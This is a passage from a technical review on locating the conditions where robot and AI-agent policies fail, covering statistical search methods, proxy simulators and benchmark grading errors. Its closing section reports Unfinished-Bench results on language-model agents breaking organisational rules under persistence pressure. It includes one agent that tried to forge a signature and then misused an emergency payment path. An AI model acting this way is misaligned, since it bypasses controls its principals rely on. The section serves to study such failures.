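### Decision trees and subgroups

A decision tree splits all the runs in two with the question that best separates failures from successes, then splits each part again. ter Horst and colleagues compared trees with PRIM on 10,000 points whose true region was a rectangle turned by 45 degrees, a shape that a box with sides parallel to the axes can't match.

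| Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Ordinary tree (CART) | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tree with slanted cuts | 2 | 80% | 84% |

The slanted tree scored slightly better, but each of its cuts uses a weighted sum of the factors, such as 0.6 times one factor minus 0.4 times another, which is hard to explain or act on. Ter Horst and colleagues still prefer PRIM, partly because an analyst can pick any box along the trajectory, while the ordinary tree gives a single answer.

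PRIM and ordinary trees choose one cut at a time, so they can miss a combination of factors when no single factor changes the failure rate. For example, the robot that chose its task from the camera viewpoint fails when viewpoint A comes with instruction D, or viewpoint B with instruction C. If testers run all four pairings equally often, and these two always fail while the other two succeed, the failure rate is 50% for each viewpoint and each instruction. No first cut raises the failure rate, so the search may stop immediately. Rainy nights are easier to find, because removing dry weather raises the failure rate from 1.9% to 9.9%, and removing daytime then raises it to 90%.

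Subgroup discovery can search combinations directly. *Knowledge-Augmented Explainable and Interpretable Learning for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) describes it as a search for local patterns, usually conditions joined by "and". A common way to score a subgroup is

$$q = n^a\,(p - p_0),$$

where $n$ is the number of runs in it, $p$ is its failure rate, $p_0$ is the overall failure rate, and $a$ sets how much size counts. In 10,000 runs of the rainy-night policy, with $a = 1$, rainy nights score 88 and rain scores 80. With $a = 0.5$, the scores are 8.8 and 2.5. With $a = 0$, size doesn't count at all, and a subgroup consisting of one unlucky run would win, so the tester has to set a minimum size.

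Ten factors with two settings each already give 1,160 candidate rules with up to three conditions. Some of these will show high failure rates by chance, so the selected rule needs to be tested on fresh runs.

### Fitting a boundary

When failures become gradually more common along a continuous factor, a formula can describe the edge of the region better than a box. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, simulated a robot arm picking up and placing objects in 20,000 runs that varied eight factors. Half the runs covered the full ranges evenly, and half concentrated on ranges where the arm had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. Kim then fitted a logistic regression to two of the factors, friction $\mu$ and mass $m$ in kilograms:

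$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = -1.469 + 3.691\mu - 0.419m - 1.400\mu m.$$

The last term is an interaction, which makes extra friction less helpful for heavier objects. At 50% success, the left side is zero, and solving for $\mu$ gives the friction that the arm needs:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419m}{3.691 - 1.400m}.$$

The ratio is 1.511/3.551 = 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 1.888/2.291 = 0.82 for a 1.0 kg object. The paper's text gives 0.62 for the 1.0 kg object, which doesn't match its formula.

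An arm at this boundary still fails half the time. For a floor of 90% success, the left side of the regression has to be $\ln 9$, or about 2.20, which moves the boundary a long way:

| Mass | Friction for 50% success | Friction for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 0.43 | 1.04 |
| 1.0 kg | 0.82 | 1.78 |

The highest friction tested was 1.2, so according to the formula, a 1.0 kg object is in the fragile region at every friction tested.

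Kim also turns the results into separate limits for the operator, including friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kg. For an object at both limits, the formula predicts only 33% success. Separate limits are easy to apply, but they leave out the interaction that the formula was meant to capture.

There are several reasons not to rely on these numbers. The paper comes from AgentAI, the company behind ROBOGATE, and the boundary describes a scripted controller, not a learned policy. The fit is also modest: a related risk model with more factors has an AUC of 0.78, so it ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one in 78% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

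Kim also tested seven learned models in a separate set of 68 scenarios, and all seven failed every time, even with standard objects and lighting. One of them, a fine-tuned version of GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of runs on a set of LIBERO tasks. Kim attributes the collapse to differences between the two simulators and points out that the scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios. But a scripted controller presumably doesn't rely on the camera images or on the code that converts a model's outputs into arm movements, so its success can't rule out a mismatch in either. Because the learned models never succeeded, Kim also couldn't fit a boundary between success and failure for them.

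A developer puzzled by one decision can search for the nearest edge of the region where the policy makes that decision, without fitting a model. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, start from one situation and change its factors step by step. They record all the connected situations in which the policy takes the same action, and the smallest change that makes it act differently. For a trained policy driving a simulated taxi, a decision to pick up a passenger held in only three situations, while a decision to drive south held in 125. The small region is not a sign of fragility, because picking up is only correct when the taxi is at the passenger's location.

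### Which factors matter

With many factors, a tester may want to know which ones to keep before looking for boxes or boundaries. Sobol indices divide the variance of an outcome among the factors. For the success rate $s$ and factor $x_i$, the first-order index $S_i$ and the total index $T_i$ are

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x_i])}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}, \qquad T_i = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{all factors except } x_i])}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}.$$

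$S_i$ measures the effect of the factor by itself, and $T_i$ also includes its interactions with other factors. The method assumes that the factors vary independently, as *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) points out.

For the rainy-night policy, rain and darkness each have a first-order index of 9% and a total index of 91%. The large gap means that neither factor should be studied alone, but it doesn't show that rainy nights are the bad combination.

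Ranking factors by variance can also obscure a small region where success drops sharply. Suppose a change of camera lowers success by 20 points in half of all runs. That adds more variance than the collapse on rainy nights (0.010 against 0.008), so the camera would rank first, and a tester who kept only the top factor would miss the fragile region.

Estimating the indices takes many runs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Space Debris Capture with Active Tether-Net Systems* (2026), a study of nets for catching debris in orbit, uses a standard method that starts with two tables of randomly chosen conditions. For each factor, the tester makes another table by taking that factor's column from one table and all other columns from the other. With eight factors and 1,000 rows per table, the ten tables require 10,000 runs.

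Fitting a predictive model to the results makes it possible to calculate the indices from fewer runs. *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations* (2026) did this for the wheels of a planetary rover. The wheel's outer radius had a first-order index of about 77% and a total index of almost 87%. The indices couldn't show whether larger wheels were better, and a separate analysis found the best radius between about 9 and 12 cm.

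*RoboLab* approaches the question from the other end, by training a neural network to estimate which conditions are likely given that a run failed. Bayes' rule turns this into a failure rate:

$$\Pr(\text{failure} \mid x) = \Pr(\text{failure}) \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{failure})}{P(x)}.$$

Rainy nights make up 47.6% of failures but 1% of runs, so their failure rate is 47.6 times the average of 1.89%, or 90%.

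### A map of likely failures

The methods so far need a list of factors. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, instead search a space that a neural network learns from images and text, where similar situations lie close together. The method has four steps:

1. Run the robot's policy under a limited set of changes, such as new object colours or lighting, and label each run as a success or failure.
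2. Train a network to turn each run's image and description into 512 numbers, called an embedding, so that runs with the same outcome end up close together.
3. Train a second policy by reinforcement learning to move through this space towards failures. Each move is virtual, and the program takes its outcome from the nearest labelled run. The reward is lower far from any labelled run, and repeating the same move costs points.
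4. Use the second policy's probability of choosing each change as a map of where the robot is likely to fail.

These probabilities rank the changes but aren't failure rates. When the second policy chooses from a fixed list, its probabilities add up to 100%, so two changes that both cause failure every time might get 50% each.

Sagar and colleagues report that RoboMD found up to 23% more distinct vulnerabilities than baselines that use vision-language models. It was also 81% accurate, on average across three tasks, at predicting which of two situations would lead to failure, compared with 54% for the best vision-language model and 50% for guessing. But those models don't learn by repeatedly testing the robot's policy, so the results don't show how RoboMD compares with failure-search methods that do.

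RoboMD's accuracy was between 61% and 80%, depending on the task, for 21 changes absent from its training data. It takes each outcome from the nearest labelled run, so it is probably least reliable for failures unlike any in the original set. The map was still useful for choosing training data. Fine-tuning one policy on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest raised the policy's accuracy from 68% to 93%, while fine-tuning on all known failures raised it to 85% and took about seven times as much data.

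### When nobody recorded the cause

Suppose a warehouse robot fails whenever low sun shines into its camera, which happens in 30% of afternoon runs and never at other times. If the testers recorded the time of day but not the glare, the best available rule is "afternoon", which has 100% coverage and 30% density. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the density but wouldn't raise it. The rule would also be wrong in a building with east-facing windows, where the robot would fail in the morning.

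Testers can detect a hidden cause of this kind by repeating failed runs immediately. If the afternoon failures were pure chance, about 30% of the repeats would fail, but if the sun is still shining into the camera, nearly all of them will. From the higher failure rate, testers can tell that they have left something out, but not what it is.

The cause may still be visible in the recordings. Slice discovery, developed mainly for image classifiers, looks for groups of similar images on which a model makes many errors. According to *CB-SLICE* (2026), early methods found clusters in a model's embeddings but didn't explain them, while Domino (2022) embeds images and text in the same space, so it can retrieve a phrase that matches each cluster. For the warehouse robot, a good phrase would be "bright glare from a window".

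*FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that clusters often lack a single clear meaning, and that a fixed set of images makes it hard to isolate the factor behind the errors. If every image with glare also shows a blue floor, no analysis of those images can separate their effects, so someone has to test glare on a floor of another color. Clusters can also miss causes that depend on how objects relate, such as a cup partly hidden behind a box. *GH-ESD* (2025) therefore has a language model propose causes, uses a vision-language model to find the matching parts of the images, and then tests statistically whether errors are more common there.

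*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses a vision-language model to explain each robot failure from the video frames around it. A language model then groups the explanations and names each group. It repeats the grouping several times with differently worded prompts and merges the results, so that the groups depend less on any one prompt. On recordings of kitchen tasks, another language model judged that the explanations matched experts' reasons for 76% of simulated failures and 57% of real ones, so many of the real failures could end up in the wrong group.

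Gupta and colleagues' method uses only failed runs, so it gives each group's share of the failures, not its failure rate. In the rainy-night example, dry days account for 43% of failures even though the policy succeeds 99% of the time on them. The group names can also describe what the robot did wrong instead of when to expect failures. One of their examples is rear-end collisions caused by "insufficient following distance", which helps an engineer see what to fix but doesn't help an operator decide which trips to avoid.

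Another option is to look inside the policy. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a policy's internal activity into features that researchers can study one at a time. They link each feature to the robot's position, movement or surroundings, and change some features to see how the robot's actions respond. By comparing successful and failed runs, they learn how the features behave before a failure. This can work even if nobody listed the cause as a factor, but the signal appears only after the run has started. A robot could use it to stop early, but an operator deciding whether to send the robot out would still need a condition visible beforehand.

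## How can a real fragile region be told from an artefact of the test?

A search that tries a thousand rules and keeps the one with the most failures always returns a rule, even if the policy has no fragile region. The failures may be due to chance, conditions where no policy could succeed, errors in the grading script, or a defect in the simulator. Repeating the same test exposes only chance, so the other three causes need separate checks.

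### Bad luck

Suppose a tester divides the conditions into 1,000 separate regions and runs the policy 50 times in each, and the policy's true success rate is 90% in every region. The chance of 38 or fewer successes (76%) in any one region is 0.32%, so about three regions will score that low by luck. The lowest score among the 1,000 regions will average about 74%, which is 16 percentage points below the true rate.

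Each region's score is a fair estimate on its own, but if the tester picks the lowest-scoring region and uses the same runs to measure how bad it is, that region tends to look worse than it is. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026), which deals with subgroups of patients in clinical trials, explains when it matters. If one subgroup's result is far from the rest, it will be selected despite the noise, and selection adds almost no bias. If several are nearly tied, noise determines which one is selected, and a fresh sample could easily lead to a different choice. A region with 10% success among regions with 90% is far from the rest, so the bias is mostly a problem for milder weaknesses.

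One remedy is to require stronger evidence for every region, as the Bonferroni correction does by dividing the acceptable chance of a false alarm equally among the regions, as in stratified testing. With 1,000 regions and a 5% chance overall, a region must have 34 or fewer successes (68%) to count as fragile. Another remedy is to use the first runs only to pick out regions that look fragile, then judge those regions on new runs alone. The table compares the two remedies, assuming that one of the regions has a true success rate of 70%.

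| Rule for claiming a region | Total runs | Chance of at least one false claim | Chance of finding the 70% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 or fewer successes in 50 | 50,000 | 96% | 86% |
| 34 or fewer successes in 50 (Bonferroni) | 50,000 | 2% | 43% |
| 38 or fewer, then 39 or fewer in 50 fresh runs | about 50,200 | 3% | 79% |

Fresh runs work so well because only about four regions reach the second stage, so the tester corrects for four comparisons instead of 1,000. The extra 200 runs add less than half a percent to the total number of runs.

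The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false claims among all claims, instead of the chance of making any. The tester computes a p-value for each region, which is the probability that luck alone would give a result at least as extreme, and sorts the $L$ regions from the smallest p-value to the largest. The procedure then finds the largest $r$ for which

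$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L}$$

and keeps the first $r$ regions, where $q$ is the tolerated share of false claims. Cherian and Candès use this standard to flag groups for which a model does badly, because a false flag does less harm than a false certificate of good performance. It suits a tester deciding where to look next. An operator about to shut down a night service would probably want the stricter standard.

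Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when regions overlap, as successive PRIM boxes do, because the same unlucky runs appear in many of the boxes. *Chiseling* (2025) instead tests a series of shrinking regions in order, with each test valid given the earlier ones, and reports the largest region that passes. *SubROC* (2025) searches for subgroups in one part of the data and tests them in the other by comparing each with 1,000 random groups of the same size.

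### How far a pattern can shrink

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, looked for patterns in the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The model correctly answered 56 of 115 questions about long documents. SliceLine, an existing search tool, found groups of questions with error rates of 85% to 93%. But none of the 41 question properties the researchers tested, such as length and subject, passed their checks.

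In a separate analysis of the same answers, questions dense with names had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the half of the data used for the search. In the other half, the gap was 5 points. The first gap had a p-value of 0.008, but the search tested 34 properties, and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests raised the p-value to 0.28.

A real pattern persisted under the same check. In a test built for the purpose, the model had to find a code by following links between tables. Its error rate was 7.5% when the code was one lookup away and 65% when it was three lookups away. The gap between these error rates was 67 percentage points in the first half of the data and 48 in the second.

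The model's errors on the long documents may still have followed a pattern, even though Repantis and colleagues confirmed none there. In simulations with samples of that size, they confirmed a true gap of 15 points only 4% of the time, and a gap had to be about 46 points for them to confirm it 80% of the time. Their own method for setting the threshold also did worse than Benjamini–Hochberg. In simulated audits of the long-document questions where no real pattern existed, their method still confirmed at least one 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

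### What counts as a fresh run

Fresh runs have to vary whatever the claim generalises over. If the region is "heavy, slippery objects" and all 50 fresh runs use the same mug, they can only confirm a problem with that mug. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes this point about objects a robot has never seen, where the sample size is the number of objects, not the number of runs. The survey also describes a team at the Toyota Research Institute that runs each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots, in random order, without telling the evaluators which policy is running. Random order also matters when testing a region, because if all the dark runs come last, a worn gripper may cause failures that look like an effect of darkness.

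Checking the results after every run and stopping once they look bad enough also produces false findings, because each check is another chance for random variation to pass the threshold. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents tests for comparing two robot policies. These tests remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results, and they need up to 70% fewer runs than tests with a fixed sample size. Comparing runs inside and outside a region is a similar problem, so the tests could probably save runs there too.

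### Impossible tasks

A condition in which every policy fails still belongs to the fragile region, because the operator has to avoid it, but retraining the policy would not help. To identify such conditions, the tester has to find out how well the best possible policy could do in them.

Physics can sometimes show whether any policy could have avoided a failure. A car moving at speed $v$ with maximum braking $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 20 metres per second, that is 25 metres on a dry road with $a = 8$ m/s², and 50 metres on a wet one with $a = 4$ m/s². If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car can't stop on the wet road even if it reacts instantly. But at 15 metres per second it would need only 28 metres, so a policy that slowed down for the rain might have stopped in time. The tester should therefore work out whether the collision was avoidable from the start of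 the run, when the policy could still choose its speed. Warner and colleagues classed some truck collisions as unavoidable, but those too might have been avoidable from earlier in the run.

When no formula applies, the tester can run a reference policy or a human operator under the same conditions. *WorldFailBench* does this for its scenes from the RoboTwin simulator. An expert planner attempts each randomly generated scene first, and the benchmark keeps only the scenes where the planner succeeds.

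A single success by the reference proves that the task is possible, but a failure is only weak evidence that it is impossible, since the reference may have weaknesses of its own. The reference may also have advantages that the policy lacks. For example, a planner that reads the cup's position from the simulator can show that the arm can reach the cup, but not that the camera can see it. Kim's use of a scripted controller in ROBOGATE similarly leaves it unclear why the learned models scored zero.

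Even when a task is possible, the chosen floor may be too high for any policy to reach. If the best available policy succeeds in 60% of runs in thick fog, every policy counts as fragile there under a floor of 90%. Regret, the shortfall from the best available policy, is more informative because it distinguishes a policy that succeeds in 55% of these runs, and so has little room for improvement, from one that succeeds in 10%.

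### Wrong grades

Computer-use agents are language models that operate websites and desktop programs. Their benchmarks usually grade a run with a script that checks for a particular text, web address or file at the end. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models from different companies judged every run from its log and screenshots. Two groups of people judged 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

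| Benchmark | Recorded failures audited | Task done, script rejected it | Task impossible | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office workflows) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

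The 95% interval for the overall figure is 10.4% to 22.0%. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the scoring script recorded a failure. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, agents ran into a dead search engine or a check meant to block bots.

Judges differ on what counts as a wrong verdict. Among the 104 runs that all four judged, the share that each considered wrong ranged from 8% to 20%.

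Random errors at this rate can't create a deep fragile region. If a policy passes 10% of its runs in some region and 15.3% of the recorded failures are wrong, its true success rate is about 24%, still far below any sensible floor. But wrong grades cluster, as they do by benchmark in the audit. If a script accepts dates in only one format, an agent that writes them in another will be marked as failing every task that asks for a date. Those tasks would look like a fragile region with a success rate of zero, and fresh runs would confirm it because the script would reject the dates every time.

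Someone therefore has to watch the recordings of runs inside the region. Screenshots helped the two language models find more runs in which the script had rejected a finished task (14 and 10, compared with 8 and 6 without them).

Dong and colleagues audited only recorded failures, so they can't say how often a script passes a run it should have failed. Such errors can hide a fragile region, and they matter most for constraints, which many scripts never check. A reviewer should therefore watch some of the successful runs too. The *WorldFailBench* researchers compared video-based labels with the simulator's verdicts in a random tenth of the simulated reference runs, including both successes and failures, and the two agreed 99.8% of the time.

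### Predicting failures from edited images

Testing every suspect condition on a real robot is slow, so testers often use a proxy, such as a simulator. A proxy can show failures that don't occur on the real system and miss ones that do.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, used edited photographs as the proxy. They trained two policies to grasp objects with a robot arm, from more than 3,000 demonstrations on a pink table under fixed lighting. Each policy succeeded about 65% of the time under those conditions. Their system, RoboART, then predicted how each would do under twelve new ones:

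1. An image generator edits photographs from the start of ordinary runs to show the new condition, for example by adding a person beside the table. A vision-language model picks the best of four versions or rejects them all.
2. The policy's own network turns each edited image into a list of numbers, and RoboART measures how far this list is from those of ordinary images.
3. RoboART flags an image as abnormal if the distance exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold so that about 35% of ordinary images are abnormal, to match the policy's ordinary failure rate.
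4. The predicted success rate under the new condition is the share of edited images that RoboART doesn't flag.

The researchers then ran both policies on the real robot at least 20 times under each condition. The conditions were three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a table of a different height.

| | Policy with a path planner | Plain policy |
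|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between predicted and measured success | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error of the predicted success rate | 10 points | 19 points |

RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table's height would hurt performance much more than a person standing nearby. On the real robot, changing the height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

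Some of the error comes from the real tests. With 20 runs and a true success rate near 50%, the measured rate is off by about 9 points on average, so even perfect predictions would have shown about that much error. The 10-point error is therefore about as low as this experiment could show. The 19-point error is too large for noise alone to explain.

Better image editing might not help much. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the same detector real images of the new conditions, the average errors were 20 and 21 points, though this comparison is noisy too because it used about 20 images per condition instead of 100. But the method also assumes that a policy fails when its input looks unusual to it, and a policy can cope with an unusual image or fail on a familiar one. If an object becomes heavier without looking different, RoboART can't predict the effect.

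The predictions were good enough to guide training. The researchers collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to perform worst. After retraining, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and two to five times as often under other lighting and table colours.

### Correcting a proxy with a few real tests

A few real runs can correct a large number of simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* tries the policy under $n$ conditions both in reality and in simulation, and under $N$ more in simulation only. With $y$ for a real result and $f$ for a simulated one, the estimate of average real performance is

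$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i).$$

If the simulator gives 80% success over 1,000 conditions, but overestimates the real robot's success by 12 percentage points in 50 conditions tested both ways (82% against 70%), the corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%. In experiments, the method reduced the number of real runs needed by 20% to 25%, but gave no reduction when the gap between simulation and reality was too large.

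This correction is an average, so the corrected simulator can still be badly wrong about one region. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, correct the proxy separately around each condition. They first run a few real tests and train a model on the results to predict the real system's failure score, which is higher for less safe behaviour. To assess a condition $x$, they take a sample of $n$ nearby conditions, with predicted scores $\hat y_i$ and proxy scores $z_i$, and another $k$ nearby conditions with proxy scores only. The corrected score is

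$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat y_i + \beta\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} z_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat y, z)}{\operatorname{Var}(z)}.$$

Suppose the predictions for 10 conditions average 0.50, and the proxy's scores average 0.30 for those conditions and 0.40 for 90 others nearby. The difference in the proxy's scores suggests that the first 10 were easier than the neighbourhood as a whole. With $\beta = 0.8$, the corrected score is 0.50 + 0.8 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.58.

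The correction multiplies the variance by $1 - \rho^2 k/(k+n)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the predicted and proxy scores. With these sample sizes, it removes 73% of the variance when $\rho$ is 0.9, 23% when $\rho$ is 0.5 and 2% when $\rho$ is 0.15. The correction doesn't remove any bias in the model trained on the real tests.

The search then looks for conditions unlike those already tested, keeps the ones whose corrected score is above a failure threshold, and tests a varied batch of them on the real system. After each batch, it retrains the model. Parashar and colleagues tried this on four tasks:

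| Task | Proxy | Target system | Share of target tests that found a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan: planning a car's path | Playback of recorded drives | Simulation that responds to the planner | 32%, against 21–23% for random testing |
| SIMPLER: picking up a can | Simulated arm | The same arm with changed visuals | Included failures absent from the proxy |
| Quadruped: walking at a commanded speed | Simulated robot | Real Unitree Go2 robot | 60%, against 50% for a rival search |
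| KITTI: detecting vehicles | Synthetic copies of street scenes | Real street images | 24%, against 14–17% without proxy scores |

Parashar and colleagues report that their search found up to twice as many failures as random testing and rival searches, though the gains in the table are smaller. On the quadruped, the search had a clear advantage for severe failures, which occurred in 20% of its tests and none of the rival's, but that comparison used two repetitions of 30 tests.

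The proxy doesn't explain the gain on nuPlan. Its correlation with the predicted scores was only about 0.15 where failures occurred. Without proxy scores, the search found slightly more failures (35%), though they were a little less varied. The proxy clearly helped on KITTI, where the correlation was about 0.5. Only the quadruped task used a physical robot; KITTI used real photographs, and the other two targets were simulations.

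Tests on real hardware can produce artefacts too. Some of the quadruped's failures came from the test area, which the experimenters had fenced with cardboard boxes. When they commanded a high speed, the robot reached the boxes and its obstacle avoidance stopped it, which counted as failing to follow the command. It might have passed in a bigger room. The real robot also used the manufacturer's built-in controller, while the simulated one used a trained policy, so a difference between their results could come from the controller rather than the simulation.

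### Learned simulators near a boundary

World models are networks that generate the next camera image from a robot's actions, so a policy can act inside the generated video without a physical robot or a hand-built simulator. *WorldFailBench* tested seven world models as proxies for the robot or simulator. The main experiment ran five policies 50 times each on 20 tasks for two-armed robots in the RoboTwin simulator. For each task, the researchers correlated the policies' success rates in the world model with those in the simulator.

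The average correlation ranged from −0.31 to 0.60, depending on the world model. Running the simulator a second time gave a correlation of 0.94, so chance differences between runs explain little of the disagreement. The best world model on this measure, DW05, barely predicted where in a task each policy would fail (a correlation of 0.05).

The benchmark's boundary test closely follows the rule about fresh runs. The researchers moved, turned or resized one object in steps, ran the policy ten times at each step, and looked for neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 points. Two conditions with true success rates of 90% would differ by that much about 6% of the time, so some of these boundaries could have been luck. The researchers therefore fixed a list of 60 pairs and remeasured them all with new random seeds, keeping even those whose gap shrank. In RoboTwin, two such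 fresh measurements differed by 2 points or less on average for each type of change.

Some boundaries were sharp. Success fell from 100% to 0% after moving the cup from 20 to 24 cm, turning a tray from −60° to −80°, or shrinking a roller from 0.6 to 0.4 times its normal size.

The world models mostly missed these drops. Even the best world model for each type of change identified the worse of two conditions only 69% of the time for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. In 95% of the 420 comparisons, the world model understated how much performance changed. When a bottle's orientation changed from −60° to −80°, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

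World models also produce false failures. On a LIBERO task of putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket, three policies failed to grasp the soup in 18% to 36% of simulator runs, but in 98% to 100% of runs in the world model DreamDojo. A tester who relied on DreamDojo would report a much more severe weakness in grasping soup than the simulator runs show.

The boundary tests use a conventional simulator as the standard, so they don't show that a real robot would fail with the cup at 24 cm. The benchmark's real-robot tests cover two tasks on a humanoid but don't include any boundary tests.

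### What to report

A reader can reasonably believe in a fragile region if the tester reports five things. The first is a definition of the region that dates from before the confirming runs, since otherwise the tester could have redrawn the region around the failures. The second is the number of runs and failures inside and outside the region, which shows whether the policy does worse inside it. The third is an interval on that difference, which shows how much of it could be due to chance. The fourth is a check that the tasks were feasible, and the fifth is a set of runs on the real system, which rules out defects of the proxy as the cause. Someone should also have watched the recordings for the last two, because a faulty grading script or an unrealistic prop, such as a cardboard fence, can make either result wrong.

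The effect of table height in *Predictive Red Teaming* comes close to meeting this standard:

| What to report | Evidence for the table-height finding |
|---|---|
| Definition | A changed table height, one of twelve conditions on a list |
| Runs inside and outside | At least 20 at the changed height and 30 under ordinary conditions |
| 95% interval for success | About 3% to 30% inside and 47% to 79% outside |
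| Feasibility | A retrained policy succeeded at least twice as often at the changed height |
| Real system | The runs used the real robot arm |

A gap this large would occur by chance only a few times in 10,000, so it remains statistically significant after correcting for twelve conditions. But the experiment tested only one new table height, so it doesn't show whether the policy would work on a table that is one centimetre off.

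## Under which conditions do language-model agents break rules?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal through tools, such as a command line, a payment system or an email client. The language model is the policy, and the condition $x$ includes the wording of the request, the files in the folder, the available tools and whatever colleagues or other agents have written.

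The situations that language-model agents face have no natural scale. A tester can vary friction in small steps to find the point where a robot starts to slip, but there are no comparable steps between two emails, and adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. Testers therefore have to define the factors themselves. They usually write several versions of one situation that differ in a single respect, and run the agent on each.

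### Building conditions from a manual

Testers can take conditions from the written manuals that govern office work. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) splits a manual into passages, links those that refer to each other, and selects a connected group. A language model then writes a task to which those passages apply. Tasks that draw on more passages, or on passages further apart, tend to be harder, so the tester has at least one factor with a natural order.

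A language model also turns the passages into checks on the agent's tool calls. For example, the agent must not create a purchase order when asked to order a monitor that is already in stock. Because the model can make mistakes, the program separately generates a formal description of the procedure. A solver then looks for sequences of tool calls that satisfy one but break the other, and the program repairs the mismatch. Anand and colleagues produced 285 tasks in six domains this way. However, if the checks and the formal description contain the same misreading of the manual, the solver finds no mismatch.

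### The same rule in two places

The cleanest experiment with constructed factors is *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026), which uses 97 scenarios set in seven fictional organisations. In each, a user gives the agent an ordinary task and leaves. The agent can finish the task only by breaking a rule that the user has no authority to lift, for example by releasing a payment that lacks a second signature.

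The experiments varied where the rule appeared and whether the agent was pushed to persist. The rule was either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task pointed to. In the persistence condition, the agent was told to finish the job and received up to six automatic messages telling it to keep going if it stopped early. A program counted the rule as broken if the protected item had changed.

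The table gives violation rates for five of the 12 models and the average for all 12. Each model's rate is based on 194 tasks, with two variants of each scenario.

| Model | User states rule | User states rule, persistence | Rule in document | Rule in document, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.9% | 15.5% | 64.9% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 12.4% | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 5.2% | 14.9% | 60.3% | 76.3% |
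| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Average of 12 models | 4.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% | 43.6% |

A developer who tested Gemma 4 31B only with rules in the prompt would measure a violation rate of 1.5% and might reasonably deploy it, but the rate would be 66% in an office that keeps its rules in a handbook. The averages also combine two different groups of models. With the rule in a document and no persistence, six models broke it in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six broke it in 0.5% to 6.2%.

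Persistence raised the violation rate by 3.8 percentage points when the user stated the rule and by 11.4 when the rule was in a document, so its effect in percentage points depended on where the rule appeared. The effect also varied with the type of rule. For document rules against using an emergency path to skip approval, persistence raised the average violation rate from 28.6% to 50.9%. For document rules against sending data outside the organisation, the rate rose only from 42.9% to 46.1%. The tasks in these two categories also work differently, so the type of rule may not be the only cause of the difference.

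The agents had nearly always seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the 1,016 violations of document rules with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. A language model reviewed a sample of 98 of these runs and judged that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before acting.

In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. It tried to sign in an authorised person's name, but the tool rejected this. It then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second automatic message, it noted that the emergency payment option was only for payments a bank had returned, but used it anyway. When the user stated the rule instead, the model followed it through all six messages.

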